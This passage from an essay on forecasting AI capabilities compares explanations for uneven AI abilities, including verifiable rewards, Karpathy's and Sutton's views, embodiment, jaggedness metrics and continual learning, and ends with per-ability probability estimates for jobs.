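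Progress should then be fastest where a program can check whether an answer is right. A model can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate feedback on which were good, as Narayanan says, so law should lag behind mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise warns that, since reasoning models arrived, progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It could not settle the question because few suitable tests cover subjects other than programming and mathematics.

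The order in which models mastered prose and proofs is more informative. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs in 2020, but models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad only in 2025 and began solving famous open problems in large numbers in 2026. Formal mathematics is much younger than language, so under the evolutionary explanation it should have been easier for models to learn. However, models have far more prose to learn from than good mathematical reasoning. Erdil named this shortage as the one obstacle to automating research, but automatic checking then made up for it.

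The explanations can be compared on five abilities, using rough ratings:

| Ability | Age and selection | Recorded data | Checkable reward | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Hard | Easy | Easy, with labelled photographs | 2015 |
| Fluent prose | Easy | Easy | Hard | 2020 |
| Hiking a trail on legs | Hard | Hard | Easy, in simulation | 2022 |
| Proving open theorems | Easy | Hard | Easy | 2026 |
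| Tidying a stranger's home reliably | Hard | Hard | Hard | After 2025 |

Machines had acquired every ability in the table that had either plentiful data or a checkable reward by 2026. Evolutionary age correctly predicts the result for household tasks but does badly on interpreting photographs, which is the oldest ability in the table and the first that machines acquired. The table is only weak evidence, because anyone who fills it in already knows the dates. A better test would rate abilities that machines don't yet have, then check whether the ratings predict when they arrive.

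The reward explanation also has to account for the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. Either the skills models learn from checkable problems carry over to other work, or developers have found ways to grade work that simple programs can't.

### Ghosts and squirrels

*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) uses evolution, data and reward together to explain why AI abilities differ from those of animals. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that developers are "summoning ghosts" when they train language models. He describes the models as imperfect copies of humanity, distilled from its documents, and says nobody should expect them to resemble animals.

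Karpathy points out that a zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It would not get very far if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but their networks also need a starting point, which they get from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Reinforcement learning then builds on it.

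Karpathy thinks developers could make language models, which he calls ghosts, more like animals over time. He also thinks they could stay permanently different from animals, as planes are from birds, and still change the world. Moravec had used flight to argue that machines could match what nature had done, and Karpathy uses it to suggest that they needn't do it in the same way. That would make them hard to place on a scale of animals.

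The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned the comparison with evolution in an interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). Because a genome can't list a brain's connections, evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but said pretraining stores facts and, separately, builds the circuits that let a model pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt. He suspects the facts hinder the model, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

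Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that imitating people is the wrong place to start. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen by acting, seeing the consequences and adjusting throughout its life. Nobody shows a squirrel the correct muscle movements, for example. He considers language a thin layer on top of what we share with other animals, so understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

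Patel replied that people imitate a great deal. Using an example from Joseph Henrich, he said that no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error.

People who share Sutton's view often cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had first trained on them. Karpathy answers that Go is too simple and closed to show that the same approach would work in the real world. They also often cite animals, but Karpathy doesn't accept that a squirrel starts from scratch.

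Sutton's argument about squirrels has the same weakness as Brooks's, because AI has reached research mathematics without first matching a squirrel. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, since a program that already knows the rules can search for a proof without learning how the world works. That is reasonable for proofs but less convincing for freelance work, which has no fixed rules. He could still be right that learning from experience is missing and important, even though machines got so far without it. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel took a middle position, expecting language models to reach human-level intelligence first and then build successors along Sutton's lines.

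### Whether intelligence needs a body

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, proposes a test for the abilities Sutton cares about. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine had to pass for a person in written conversation. In the "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal has to cope with its surroundings as well as the real one does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Zador's group chose such tasks because they think human intelligence rests on abilities that animals have been refining for 500 million years.

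Testing whether a machine can pass as a particular animal would measure animal abilities much better than comparing computing power does. A forecaster interested in robots could learn a lot from a machine that passed as a beaver but not as a squirrel. The result would provide very little information about software, though, since a robot with a good enough program might still fail because of a weak motor.

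Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, connects models' strange mistakes with their lack of a body. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she argues that people and animals actively look for information and care what happens to them, while a language model learns by predicting text. Skill at one kind of problem is a fair guide to skill at similar ones in people, but less so in models. When Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, several models did much worse.

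If such mistakes come from lacking a body, they should persist until models have one. Mitchell says they have not gone away as models have improved. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that almost every published result of this kind describes a model that developers have since replaced, and that abilities missing from one generation have appeared in the next. If more training on text and puzzles removes a mistake, the model did not need a body to avoid it.

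Mitchell is more persuasive about how researchers measure ability. Test questions can end up in the training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Leaked answers can't explain proofs of open problems, which had no known proofs, but they could easily inflate scores on standard tests, which supply most of the evidence on whether AI abilities are becoming less uneven.

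### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on it. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

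Very high and very low z values are capped, for example at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z values across all tasks. A model scores 0 if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task.

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests:

| Model | z in competition mathematics | z in visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
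| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is less jagged because it improved more at what it had been bad at. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tests are far too few to describe a model. The mathematics test also leaves little room to measure improvement, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct answers out of 15. A perfect score would give a z of just 2.50, so even a model that could prove famous theorems would score hardly any higher. When a model is already near the maximum score in its best subject, any improvement in its worst subject makes it look less jagged.

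*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

Khoja and Hiscott give results for some narrower abilities, and the AI company TinyFish (2026) reports figures for computer use from Stanford's AI Index:

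| Task | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 12% | 66%, about a year later | 72% |
| Spatial reasoning | 43.8% (GPT-4o) | 70.8% (GPT-5) | 88.9% |
| Spatial navigation memory | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (GPT-5) | Higher |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% (GPT-4) | 0% (GPT-5) | 100%, by definition |

The gap between models and people fell from 60 percentage points to 6 in computer use, and from 45 to 18 in spatial reasoning. Other weaknesses were still large in early 2026. TinyFish cites a leading model that read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the AI Index's finding that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

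TinyFish concludes that the unevenness isn't obviously shrinking. The Algorithmic Bridge discusses a more pessimistic view, in which AI's strengths grow while its weaknesses stay as severe as before. The figures for computer use and spatial reasoning are evidence against that view, though long-term memory fits it well. Most likely, models are catching up with people in many tasks on a screen while moving further ahead in mathematics and programming, so the gap between their best and worst abilities could be growing even as their weaknesses disappear.

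Human abilities are uneven too. As The Algorithmic Bridge points out, we are very good at reading faces and bad at probability because of what our ancestors needed to survive. AI could overtake us at everything we do and still be much better at some tasks than others. This unevenness matters less to a forecaster than whether, and when, AI reaches human level in a particular area where it is now weak.

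### Forecasting one ability at a time

Sarma and colleagues observe that a system ahead of people in 80 per cent of domains might be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent. Placing the system on an animal scale doesn't help to decide which. If a model can prove theorems but can't learn from yesterday's mistakes, calling it "half a mouse" doesn't help predict how long that missing ability will take to develop.

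Khoja and Hiscott consider what sort of advance each missing ability needs. They think ordinary research and engineering will probably be enough for sight, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory. But they expect learning continuously from experience to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, though not as large as the transformer.

Animals routinely adapt when conditions change. In one experiment that Mathis describes, researchers trained mice to move a joystick and then applied a force that pushed it off course for 100 trials. The mice adjusted within the session. People can relearn even basic skills. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, gives the example of patients who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

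A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. It can also use the current conversation, but only holds this in working memory until the session ends. Patel calculated that training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 leaves about 0.07 bits in the parameters for each word fragment, while a fragment in the current conversation takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times as much.

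Developers can't simply let a model's parameters keep changing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed explains that a model that updates itself on one new example damages much of what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its models on a large batch, but this method doesn't let one user teach the model something specific.

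Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". His method gives every parameter its own learning rate, so that most of them barely change when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random connections, because an ordinary network gradually loses its ability to learn new things. He and Javed have founded a company to develop the method, which gives them an incentive to sound confident, and they hope to have it working well within a couple of years. In October 2025 Karpathy guessed that fixing this and the other shortcomings of AI agents would take about a decade, though he admitted that the number came mostly from intuition.

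Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a company will release a model that scores above 95 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. These forecasts depend heavily on continual learning, because a model with zero for long-term memory storage and full marks for the other nine abilities would score only 90 per cent. To pass 95 per cent, it would need more than half the marks for memory storage. So Khoja must think there is at least a 50 per cent chance of major progress on continual learning by the end of 2028.

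AI may not need to keep learning after training to affect the economy. Models with fixed parameters can already complete many freelance projects and prove theorems. Developers can also give a model written notes from earlier sessions, or train a new version every few months. These substitutes may be enough for work that comes in self-contained pieces, but they are less likely to be enough for a job that takes a person a year to learn, especially if most of what that person learns is never written down. Mitchell similarly argues that jobs are more than lists of separate tasks.

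A forecaster can therefore give each ability its own probability and then ask which jobs need it. Suppose someone puts a 50 per cent chance on reliable continual learning by the end of 2028, and a 20 per cent chance on robots that handle unfamiliar objects as well as people do by the same date. If a plumber's work needs both, the chance that machines could do all of it by then is at most 20 per cent, or 10 per cent if the two advances are independent. Translating short documents may need neither ability.
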